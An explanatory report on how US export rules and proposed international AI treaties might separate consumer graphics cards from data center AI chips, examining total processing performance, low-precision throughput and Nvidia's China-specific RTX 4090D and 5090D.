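# Performance metrics that separate consumer graphics cards from controlled AI chips

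## What a line between gaming cards and AI chips has to do

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs a large number of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed it to draw the images in video games, and it is now the standard hardware for building and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Manufacturers sell GPUs in two main forms. A consumer card is sold to individuals, mainly for playing games. A data center chip is one that its maker designs or sells for server facilities, including those where AI companies train their largest models.

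The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, and several groups of researchers have proposed international limits on AI training. Either policy needs a legal line that catches hardware useful for training large models and leaves gaming hardware alone. Most candidates for that line are numbers, such as a chip's arithmetic speed or the size of its memory. US rules add a criterion without a number, namely whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. The line is hard to draw because the two kinds of product share much of their design and usually their manufacturer. Nvidia holds more than 80 percent of the market for desktop GPUs and more than 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

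### Why one processor serves both games and AI

To draw a frame of a game, a graphics card calculates the color of millions of pixels, and the calculation for one pixel depends very little on the others. A GPU therefore contains thousands of small arithmetic units, and groups of them carry out the same instruction on different data. Their basic step is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) repeats that step many times, and matrix multiplication is the core computation in an AI model.

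In 2017 Nvidia began adding matrix units, which multiply small matrices in one step, to its chips and called them Tensor Cores. The first version could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add operations, in one clock cycle. The presence of matrix units does not distinguish AI chips from gaming cards, because Nvidia's gaming cards have had them since 2018. Games use them for DLSS, software in which a neural network generates most of the pixels on the screen so that the card has fewer to draw conventionally. Nvidia's technical paper on the RTX 50 series of gaming cards describes these units as critical for both training and inference.

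Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. The computer runs examples through the model, measures the error and calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly and repeats the cycle with new examples. During inference, the computer uses the trained model to calculate an output, and the parameters stay fixed. Both training and inference consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so a chip that is fast at one is usually useful for the other.

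A chip's speed depends on the bit length of its arithmetic, which is the number of binary digits that store each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while AI models mostly use 16, 8 or even 4. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and it also halves the memory that the numbers fill. A speed figure therefore means little if readers don't know the bit length, or whether the figure assumes that many of the values are zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have had a shortcut for matrices in which at least two of every four neighboring values are zero, and it can double the advertised speed. Dense throughput is the speed without this shortcut.

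The arithmetic units also need a steady supply of numbers from the card's memory. Memory capacity is how much data that memory holds, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip reads and writes it. Consumer cards use GDDR, a relatively cheap type of memory. Most large AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is faster but more expensive and comes in stacks with a very wide connection to the processor. Memory type does not separate the two groups cleanly, since Nvidia also sells data center chips that use GDDR and are based on its desktop designs.

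Players and AI companies differ most in their need for fast links between chips. A game runs on one card, while a large training run divides the work among many chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results and parameter updates. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), large-scale training needs thousands of chips with fast connections, while efficient inference needs dozens to low hundreds. Separate groups of chips doing inference exchange little beyond pieces of text. Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, is therefore another candidate for the legal line.

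### Export controls and training caps

Export control is the purpose that is already written into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued its first rules on AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later. The revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains BIS's concern that China could use AI models trained on advanced chips to improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance. BIS also wrote that it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade, which includes a large trade in gaming cards.

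The rules have changed direction more than once since then, but they still depend on a definition of the controlled chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November the agency tightened other rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It added license requirements for five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, and a control on chips for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The new controls still rely on 3A090, the entry in the US control list that covers advanced AI chips and sorts them mainly by processing performance.

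Caps on AI training exist only as proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations and require monitoring of all but small clusters of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international limits, of which four specify thresholds and the others concentrate on verification. Such a treaty has to define AI chips, which is the same problem BIS faces. Scher and colleagues define them as chips designed primarily for AI computations, but add that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. They concede that no bright line separates AI chips from the rest, and use the total computing power of a cluster instead.

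An export rule applies at the border, and once a card has reached a buyer in China, American officials have little means of seeing how it is used. Exempting the wrong product is therefore a serious failure, while restricting a gaming card mostly means that the maker loses some foreign sales and some players abroad can't buy their first choice of hardware. A treaty with inspections could be more lenient. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that it could probably exempt consumer cards, because intelligence agencies and data center inspectors would soon notice a government or large company using them in bulk. Restrictions on them would then cost more in administration and lost trade than they were worth.

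That argument assumes a treaty aimed at large-scale computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the limit were low enough that inspectors had to check on the use of tens of AI chips, they would also have to establish that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred high-end gaming cards. Such a treaty would extend inspections to private homes, which an export rule does not.

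### Five tests for a metric

Whatever the policy, a metric has to cover few gaming cards by mistake, miss few AI chips, be something an outsider can work out from a data sheet, be hard for a chipmaker to design around, and stay useful as chips improve.

A rule wrongly catches a product when it controls one made for gaming. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, BIS officials probably wanted a lower performance limit in 2023, since a buyer could make up for weaker data center chips by using more of them. A lower limit alone would also have covered gaming cards and discontinued server chips that the government did not want to control, so BIS added two further criteria. Even then, Nvidia needed permission to sell its best gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, in China. The harm depends on how many people buy the card, so a rule that catches only the most expensive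 model does far less damage than one that catches the cards most players own.

Judging which products a rule wrongly exempts is harder, because "training-capable" is a matter of degree. Any recent gaming card can train a small model. The policy question is whether a buyer could combine enough exempt cards to replace data center chips. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) cites news reports of Chinese workshops that refit gaming cards for AI work, such as by upgrading their memory chips, and estimates that Chinese buyers could probably acquire millions of consumer cards this decade.

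The line has to use a metric that can be measured, and this caused trouble from the start. The 2022 rules used trillions of operations per second, but a company or trade group objected that neither the rules nor the industry defined "operation" consistently. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it in 2023 with total processing performance, for which it set out objective criteria. Even a clear formula needs published inputs. When CSET classified more than 100 chips under the new rules, it could not find the area of some of them, so it could not calculate their performance density. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to infer some figures for Nvidia's latest chips because the company's public documents have become less thorough. The speeds that makers publish are theoretical peaks that real programs may never reach, but they can be compared across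 products, which is most of what a legal line requires.

Designing around a limit is legal, and Nvidia has done it. The company built chips for the Chinese market that stayed below the 2022 rules' limit on interconnect speed. BIS concluded that such chips could be nearly as good for training AI models and dropped the criterion, CSET reports. Chipmakers will give up whatever their customers miss least, so a metric is hard to design around only to the extent that lowering it also makes the chip worse at training. IAPS knew of no technical definition robust enough, and advised BIS to keep asking what a chip was designed or marketed for until someone found one. Commercial incentives can also work in the regulator's favor. Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards, and GPU makers in general have reason to steer businesses toward their more expensive products.

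Finally, the line has to keep working as chips improve. A fixed limit may separate the two markets well when it is adopted but badly a few years later, as ordinary gaming cards reach speeds that only data center chips used to have. How quickly a limit becomes outdated depends on the metric. Across Nvidia's data center GPUs from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that dense 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, speed increases roughly elevenfold in five years, and memory capacity and bandwidth each increase less than threefold.

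A metric can also become outdated when chipmakers change their priorities. Fast 64-bit arithmetic used to distinguish many of Nvidia's data center chips from its gaming chips, which have only enough 64-bit circuitry for programs to run correctly. AI has little use for such precision, and Nvidia sharply reduced 64-bit speed in the B300, its top data center chip of 2025. A line based on 64-bit speed could now cover the older H100 but not the B300.

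### The test chips

Eleven products cover most of the disputed range, and some are closely related. Nvidia uses the same chip design, GB202, in the RTX 5090 gaming card and in its professional cards. Nvidia's 2025 conference presentation *RTX 5090* covers that card and the RTX PRO 6000 together. Del Sozzo and colleagues count a server version of the RTX PRO 6000 among the data center chips.

- GeForce RTX 5080: a high-end gaming card of 2025, with a smaller chip than the RTX 5090.
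- GeForce RTX 5090: the top gaming card of the same series, which Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page also promotes for running advanced AI models.
- GeForce RTX 4090: the top gaming card of the previous generation, released in 2022.
- RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell: a workstation card for designers, engineers and other professionals, with more memory than the RTX 5090.
- L20: a data center chip for the Chinese market, from the same design generation as the RTX 4090.
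- H20: a reduced relative of the H100, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rules.
- A100: Nvidia's leading data center chip of 2020.
- H100: the A100's successor of 2022, and the unit in which researchers often express computing power.
- H200: a version of the H100 with larger and faster memory.
- B300: a data center chip of 2025 that, as Nvidia describes it, joins two pieces of silicon so that they work as a single processor.
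- A desktop Mac with large shared memory: a personal computer from Apple in which the general-purpose processor and the graphics processor use the same pool of memory.

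## Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed at multiplying and adding numbers, multiplied by the bit length of those numbers. It is the main figure in 3A090, so checking whether US export rules cover a chip usually starts with calculating its TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the metric in October 2023, after companies complained that the 2022 rules were too complex. One commenter wrote that only a small group of experts could fully understand them, and that other firms would either break them unknowingly or hold back legitimate exports to be safe. BIS (2023) disagreed that the rules were so obscure, but after extensive discussions with its technical advisory committees, it rewrote 3A090 to simplify the calculations.

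### The formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can complete each second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because makers conventionally count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The speeds on data sheets normally include that doubling already, so a reader with the right published number of trillions of operations per second can simply multiply it by the bit length to get total processing performance.

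The regulation's technical notes, reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), specify how to calculate total processing performance. Bit length means "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation," so multiplying a 4-bit number by a 16-bit number counts as a 16-bit operation. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts, so a maker can't avoid the rule by citing a format in which its chip is slow. Only dense throughput counts, which excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. The speed must be the "maximum value theoretically possible," which is assumed to be the highest value the maker claims in its own literature.

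Under the notes, TPP is "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit," not over the whole circuit board. The US control list also treats several pieces of silicon in one package as an integrated circuit, so the two halves of Nvidia's B300 count together. Under the same wording, two separately packaged chips on one card would each have their own TPP.

### The RTX 4090, step by step

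According to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 4090 has 512 matrix units and a boost clock (its rated speed under load) of 2.52 billion cycles per second. Each unit can complete 128 multiply-and-add steps per cycle on 16-bit numbers.

1. All the matrix units together complete 512 × 128 = 65,536 steps per cycle.
2. At 2.52 billion cycles per second, that makes about 165.2 trillion steps per second, which is the MacTOPS figure.
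3. Counting each step as two operations gives 330.3 trillion operations per second, the dense 16-bit speed that Nvidia publishes.
4. Multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 5,285.

The other formats must also be checked. The card is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at 660.6 trillion operations per second, so the score is again 5,285 (660.6 × 8). With 4-bit integers, the speed doubles again and the score stays the same. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs outside the matrix units, reaches only 82.6 trillion operations per second, for a score of 2,643. The highest score is therefore 5,285.

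There are two easy ways to overstate the RTX 4090's total processing performance. The first is to start from Nvidia's advertised figure of 1,321 trillion AI operations per second, which is for 8-bit numbers and assumes the shortcut for zeros. Multiplying it by 8 gives more than 10,500, double the legal value. The second is to read the word "aggregated" too literally and add the score of the ordinary arithmetic units to that of the matrix units, which gives about 7,900. Nvidia evidently does not calculate the score this way, since the RTX 4090D, which it later designed to comply with the rule, would also have exceeded the limit by a wide margin.

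### The 4,800 threshold

3A090 covers every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including chips made for games. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip meets this threshold if it performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The entry's lower tiers, which also depend on performance density, apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers, so the entry covers a gaming card only if its TPP is at least 4,800.

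A gaming card above the threshold needs clearance but is not banned. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a license exception that lets an exporter notify the agency of a planned sale to China or another arms-embargoed country instead of applying for a license. According to corrections that BIS (2024) published the following April, the notice must state the card's TPP and performance density and include a data sheet or other evidence of what the maker designed and marketed it for. BIS then has 25 calendar days to reply that the exporter needs a license after all.

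The 4,800 threshold is older than the current formula. It comes from the October 2022 rules, which controlled a chip only if it exceeded both 4,800 and a limit on interconnect speed. Later rules have kept the threshold, and it still determines which chips need a license. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a higher threshold of 21,000, which together with a limit on memory bandwidth determines which chips can get case-by-case review for export to China.

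BIS named two chips that fit under the higher limit, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data center company Introl, puts their scores at 15,832 and 20,800, so the AMD chip is about 1 percent below the limit. Because the limit is so close to an existing product's score, BIS seems to have decided which products to allow and then chosen the number.

The November 2026 rule amends the control list again. The changes listed in the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) include the formal repeal of a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced, but no new TPP threshold for chips. Morrison Foerster's overview of the changes doesn't list one either, so the 4,800 threshold that BIS first set four years earlier appears to be unchanged.

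### The test chips compared

The table lists the TPP of each test chip from highest to lowest. The values for Nvidia's products follow from the speeds in its specifications. Nvidia sells several versions of the H100 and B300, and the table uses the fast server modules rather than the somewhat slower versions. Apple does not publish a matrix speed for its graphics processors, so the value for the Mac is an estimate based on the 2025 Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip.

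| Product | Sold mainly for | Dense speed used (trillion operations per second) | TPP | At or above 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Data centers | 15,000 at 4 bits | about 60,000 | Yes |
| H200 | Data centers | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | Yes |
| H100 | Data centers | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Workstations | 2,000 at 4 bits | about 8,000 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | Games | 838 at 8 bits | about 6,700 | Yes |
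| RTX 4090 | Games | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | Yes |
| A100 | Data centers | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | Yes |
| RTX 5080 | Games | 450 at 8 bits | about 3,600 | No |
| H20 | Data centers (China) | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | No |
| L20 | Data centers (China) | 239 at 8 bits | 1,912 | No |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | Personal computing | about 28 at 32 bits | about 900 | No |

The Mac's score covers only its graphics processor. The rule would also count the chip's general-purpose processor and its separate unit for AI calculations, but they would probably not raise the score above the L20's.

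The scores of gaming cards and data center chips overlap over a wide range. The RTX 5090 scores about a third more than the A100, which companies used to train many of the leading AI models of the early 2020s. The RTX 5080 is not the top card of its series, but it scores about 50 percent more than the H20, which Nvidia built specifically for AI companies.

No single threshold can sort these products correctly. Leaving aside the workstation card and the Mac, the table contains three gaming cards and six data center chips. A threshold of 4,800 misclassifies four of the nine, since it covers the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 but omits the H20 and L20. Any threshold would misclassify at least three. That minimum can be reached with a limit of 1,900, which would cover every data center chip and all three gaming cards, or a limit of 7,000, which would exclude the gaming cards but also the A100, H20 and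 L20.

Those errors differ in importance, and the higher limit looks better if the aim is to control only the fastest training chips. In the table, the H100 scores more than twice as high as the RTX 5090. A limit of 10,000 would fall between them and leave the workstation card uncontrolled too. But buyers can combine chips below the limit. Three A100s have nearly the same total TPP as one H100, and they have the fast links that gaming cards lack. A government that wanted to keep large amounts of AI computing power out of another country would be unlikely to accept free trade in chips like the A100.

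### The RTX 4090D

The RTX 4090 had been on sale for about a year when the 2023 rule made it subject to export controls. Its TPP of 5,285, about 10 percent over the threshold, was already too high under the 2022 rules, but those rules applied only to chips that also had a fast connection to other chips, and the card's was too slow. BIS dropped the interconnect criterion in 2023, so the card's TPP alone was enough to control it.

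Nvidia responded in December 2023 with a version for China, the RTX 4090D. It used the same chip design but had 114 active processor blocks instead of the RTX 4090's 128, with four matrix units in each block. The clock speed remained 2.52 billion cycles per second, and the card kept the same 24 gigabytes of memory and the same memory bandwidth. Repeating the calculation with 456 matrix units gives a TPP of about 4,707, which is 2 percent below the threshold. Nvidia could have kept two more blocks and still complied, with a TPP of about 4,790.

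Nvidia cut TPP by 11 percent. It said that the new card was about 5 percent slower in games at high resolution, and early reviews in China put the loss in AI work at around 10 percent. AI work slowed more because it depends more heavily on the matrix units, while the speed of a game also depends on memory and other parts that Nvidia did not change. A regulator would want a cut in TPP to have this effect, slowing AI work roughly in proportion to the cut and games by about half as much.

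But buyers can make up for a 10 percent loss by buying more cards. Nine RTX 4090Ds have slightly more TPP than eight RTX 4090s. For a Chinese company assembling gaming cards for AI, the rule therefore raised the cost of hardware by about one-eighth and required some extra electricity and space. A card's usefulness rises gradually with its speed, but its legal status changes at a TPP of 4,800, so the rule separated two nearly identical products.

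The episode is weaker evidence about products that start much further above the threshold. Nvidia had to cut the RTX 5090's TPP by 28 percent to bring it below 4,800, and it sold a reduced version of that card in China as well. An H100 would need a 70 percent cut, which would make a real difference to someone training a large model, provided that arithmetic speed limits the work.

### Why regulators like it

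Total processing performance (TPP) makes advertised speeds comparable by weighting them by the bit length of the numbers processed. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 1,321 trillion for the RTX 4090, an apparent increase of 150 percent. Most of that increase comes from quoting the newer card's speed for 4-bit numbers and the older card's for 8-bit numbers. In TPP, the increase is 27 percent. Weighting by bit length causes problems as AI moves to shorter formats, but it prevents a maker from changing a product's legal status by advertising its speed in a different format.

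The inputs to TPP are also hard to keep secret. A company that sells AI chips has to tell customers how fast they are, and the rule uses the highest speed the company claims. Understating that speed would make the chips harder to sell, and independent testers could expose this by running a simple matrix multiplication. For exports to China under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a laboratory in the United States to confirm the TPP before a shipment leaves. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the deal, and it may test a representative sample instead of every chip.

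TPP scores can be added together, so regulators can use the same unit for a single card and for a whole data center. The same policy limits the total TPP of a given product that a company may ship to China to 50 percent of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule applies to data centers that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 200 B300s.

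TPP is harder to verify when the designer isn't a well-known company with a public catalog. A factory that makes chips for other firms may not know how a design will perform, and a dishonest customer could give it a false figure. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a presumption that advanced processors leaving such factories are controlled data center chips. The factory can rebut it with a data sheet or other statement of the TPP, but BIS accepts that statement only from a designer it has approved or authorized. The factory can also use a cruder measure and show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches in its circuits. It can estimate that count itself by multiplying the chip's silicon area by the number of transistors its process can fit into each square millimeter. The November 2026 rule gives factories fewer ways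 to rebut the presumption when the designer is based in certain countries.

### Peak speed and training speed

TPP describes what a chip could do if every matrix unit were busy in every cycle, which never happens for long in a real training run. The units have to wait for data from memory, results from other chips, or slower steps that are not matrix multiplications. Gaming cards tend to lose a larger share of their peak performance than AI chips do, because they have slower memory and much slower links, so TPP overstates how useful they are for training. It understates the usefulness of the H20, because Nvidia cut that chip's arithmetic speed to comply with the rules but gave it fast memory and fast links, which the formula doesn't count.

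The definition of bit length covers only the numbers being multiplied, not the running total to which the chip adds each product. Training usually needs a 32-bit total even with 16-bit inputs, because rounding errors build up over thousands of additions. Nvidia's data center chips can keep 32-bit totals at full speed, but its gaming cards run at half speed when they do so with 16-bit inputs. The RTX 4090 falls from 330 trillion operations per second to 165 trillion. At that speed, its score would be 2,643 instead of 5,285, and the RTX 5090's would be about 3,350. Both would be well below the A100's score, which would stay at 4,992.

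A regulator could write this into the formula by counting only operations with a 32-bit total. This rule would remove the overlap between the gaming cards and the A100 for 16-bit work, although the H20 and L20 would still score lower than the RTX 4090. It would also be fragile, because Nvidia chose the half-speed limit for commercial reasons. The RTX 5090 already runs at full speed with 32-bit totals on 4-bit inputs, which brings its score back to 6,700.

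Even the theoretical peak depends partly on the clock speed a maker advertises. The regulation is based on the theoretical maximum but assumes that the maker's own claim is that maximum. The RTX 4090D complies at its advertised clock speed, but it would reach the 4,800 limit if the clock ran just 2 percent faster. Graphics cards often exceed their advertised boost clock when they are cool enough, and many owners raise it further, so a card can comply as advertised and exceed the limit in use. The extra computing is trivial, but a maker with a product just over the limit can achieve part of the needed reduction by advertising a lower clock speed.

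US regulators have corrected for the gap between peak and real speed before. An older control on whole computers, adjusted peak performance, multiplies a machine's peak speed by a weight that depends on its type of processor. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. Regulators based such weights on the share of peak speed they had observed in programs of interest. A similar weight could lower the scores of gaming cards to match their performance in training. However, BIS would then have to decide which chips belong in the gaming category before it could calculate their TPP, which was supposed to be the basis for sorting them.

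## Low-precision throughput

Low-precision throughput is a chip's speed on numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Nvidia's chips do this work fastest on their matrix units, so those units determine the chips' total processing performance (TPP). Conventional game graphics run mainly on ordinary arithmetic units and use 32-bit numbers. A maker could slow only the matrix units and sell a card that is worse for AI but equally good for conventional games. Nvidia did this in China in 2025 with the RTX 5090D.

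### Why AI can use shorter numbers

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits set the scale, and the rest hold the significant digits. The standard 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits and the 16-bit version about three.

Games need 32-bit precision mostly for positions. If a game measures distance in meters, a 32-bit coordinate can place an object 600 meters from the center of the map to within a tenth of a millimeter, but the standard 16-bit format can only move it in steps of half a meter. Surfaces that should meet would have gaps, and moving objects would jump. Sixteen bits are enough for many color calculations, but according to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090's ordinary units are no faster at 16 bits than at 32, so game developers gain little speed by switching.

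An AI model adds up thousands of products to calculate each output, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. A short format's narrow range is a harder problem. The 4-bit floating-point format contains only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia technical report. Chips extend the range by storing a shared scale for each small group of numbers. If the largest number in a group is 0.03, a scale of 0.005 lets the chip store it as 6. The chip then stores 0.011 as 2, which stands for 0.010. The industry standard MXFP4 uses one scale for every 32 numbers. Nvidia's own format, NVFP4, uses a more precise scale for every 16.

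### Weighting speed by bit length

The RTX 5090's matrix units reach 419 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 838 trillion at 8 bits and 1,676 trillion at 4 bits. Multiplying each speed by its bit length gives a TPP of about 6,704 in all three formats. The three scores match because the wiring that feeds a matrix unit carries a fixed number of bits per cycle, so it can deliver twice as many numbers when each is half as long.

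The table shows dense speeds in trillions of operations per second. A dash means the chip has no matrix hardware for that format. The B300 figures are approximate.

| Product | Ordinary units, 32-bit | Matrix units, 16-bit | Matrix units, 8-bit | Matrix units, 4-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 125 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
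| RTX 5090 | 105 | 419 | 838 | 1,676 |
| RTX 4090 | 83 | 330 | 661 | – |
| A100 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 | – |
| RTX 5080 | 56 | 225 | 450 | 900 |
| H20 | 44 | 148 | 296 | – |
| L20 | 60 | 120 | 239 | – |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | 28 | – | – | – |

8-bit speed ranks these products in the same order as TPP, so a limit on it would have the same overlap, with two gaming cards above the A100. Its advantage is that makers can comply with it without slowing conventional games much. The RTX 5090 exceeds the US threshold of 4,800 only because of its matrix units. Its ordinary units alone would score about 3,354 and could become 43 percent faster before reaching the threshold.

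The A100 and H100 complete about 30 matrix operations at 8 bits for each 32-bit operation on their ordinary units, while the gaming cards complete 8. A rule on chip design could use that ratio, but it would have to account for the H20 and L20, whose ratios are lower than those of the gaming cards.

Weighting by bit length no longer gives a chip the same score at every precision when halving the bit length more than doubles its speed. This can happen because the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks faster than their length does. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit on Nvidia's GB200 but three times as fast on the GB300, which contains the B300. The B300 therefore scores 60,000 at 4 bits but about 40,000 at 8 or 16 bits. The highest score counts, so the legal score overstates the chip's usefulness by 50% for a company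 that trains in 8 bits. The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP for some data centers equals 200 B300s by their 4-bit score and 300 by their 8-bit score.

The same design change could put a gaming card above the control threshold. If Nvidia made the RTX 5080 three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, the card's score would rise from 3,600 to about 5,400, even if its speed in other formats stayed the same. Whether the rule should count that extra speed depends on whether anyone can train AI models with 4-bit numbers.

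### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Eight-bit training is already common. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the TPP formula in 2023, 4-bit arithmetic was used mainly for inference, so a regulator could reasonably have left it out of the score. Experiments since then have weakened the case for excluding it.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text), mostly in 4 bits, and compares it with a version trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 1 percent of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding, which the researchers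 suspected was partly noise.

Nvidia has since used the method on much larger models. Its earlier work simulated 4-bit arithmetic, while *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training that used the chips' native 4-bit operations. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the developers tested switching to 8 bits late in training. The switch improved the loss but not the results on practical tests, so they trained the final model with the 4-bit method throughout. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a run with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. At three points in the run, the developers copied the model and continued training the copy in 16 bits for comparison. The 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4 percent worse on average.

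Even these runs are only partly 4-bit. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept 16 percent of the main layers in 16 bits and the master copy of the parameters in 32 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an improved method could do without the longer formats. An 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. With the last 15 percent of the network in 16 bits, it reached a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2 percent higher than in 16-bit training.

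The remaining 16-bit work limits how much fast 4-bit arithmetic can speed up training. Suppose 15 percent of the matrix work stays at 16 bits and the rest moves to 4. If 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit, as on the GB200, the matrix work as a whole runs about 2.8 times as fast. If 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast, as on the B300, it runs about 3.4 times as fast. In this example, the B300's extra 4-bit speed raises its TPP by 50 percent but its training speed by only about 24 percent.

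Gaming cards could gain more from 4-bit training, because the half-speed limit on 32-bit totals does not apply to the RTX 5090's 4-bit arithmetic. With the same 15 percent of operations at 16 bits, the card would average about 820 trillion operations per second, 2.6 times the A100's 16-bit speed, although its TPP is only a third higher. Slower memory and links would reduce that speed advantage in a real training run, but 4-bit training still makes recent gaming cards more useful relative to older data center chips than their TPP scores suggest.

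Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the hardware. AMD, its main competitor, has similar results on a smaller scale. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model and needed 5 percent more steps to reach the same loss as in 16-bit training. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic, so they did not measure any gain in speed, but if each step took half as long, training would take only slightly more than half the time.

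Developers can also benefit from low-precision numbers on chips without hardware built for them. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 671-billion-parameter model on chips from the H100's generation, which have no 4-bit matrix units. They stored and exchanged some intermediate results in 4 bits, and each chip processed 12.5 percent more text per second. For inference, *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) describes a way to run 4-bit models on matrix units made for 8-bit integers. A limit on 4-bit speed alone would therefore miss a lot of useful hardware, so a rule that uses a chip's highest score across all formats is safer.

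### The RTX 5090D

Nvidia announced the RTX 5090D for China together with the RTX 5090 in January 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, the two cards have virtually the same specifications, including clock speeds, 21,760 ordinary arithmetic units and 32 gigabytes of memory. But Nvidia cut the 5090D's advertised AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second.

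Both figures are for 4-bit numbers and assume the shortcut for zeros. Halving them gives dense speeds of 1,676 and about 1,188 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 4 gives TPPs of about 6,704 and 4,750. The 29 percent cut put the card 1 percent below the threshold. Slowing only the 4-bit format would not have been enough, because the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds would still have given a TPP of 6,704. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 vs NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 D Full Specs*, from HMC-Tech, lists the same percentage cut for 8-bit numbers and no change in ordinary 32-bit speed.

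Independent tests show no loss of graphics performance in the RTX 5090D, the Chinese version of the RTX 5090. In three 3DMark tests reported in 3DTested's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W*, the RTX 5090D at its normal settings scored 0.6 to 1.7 percent higher than the RTX 5090. Videocard Benchmarks' *GeForce RTX 5090 vs GeForce RTX 5090 D*, which averages user-submitted results, put it 6.5 percent ahead in February 2026. Nothing in the specifications would make the RTX 5090D faster, so the gap probably comes from differences in other parts of the users' computers.

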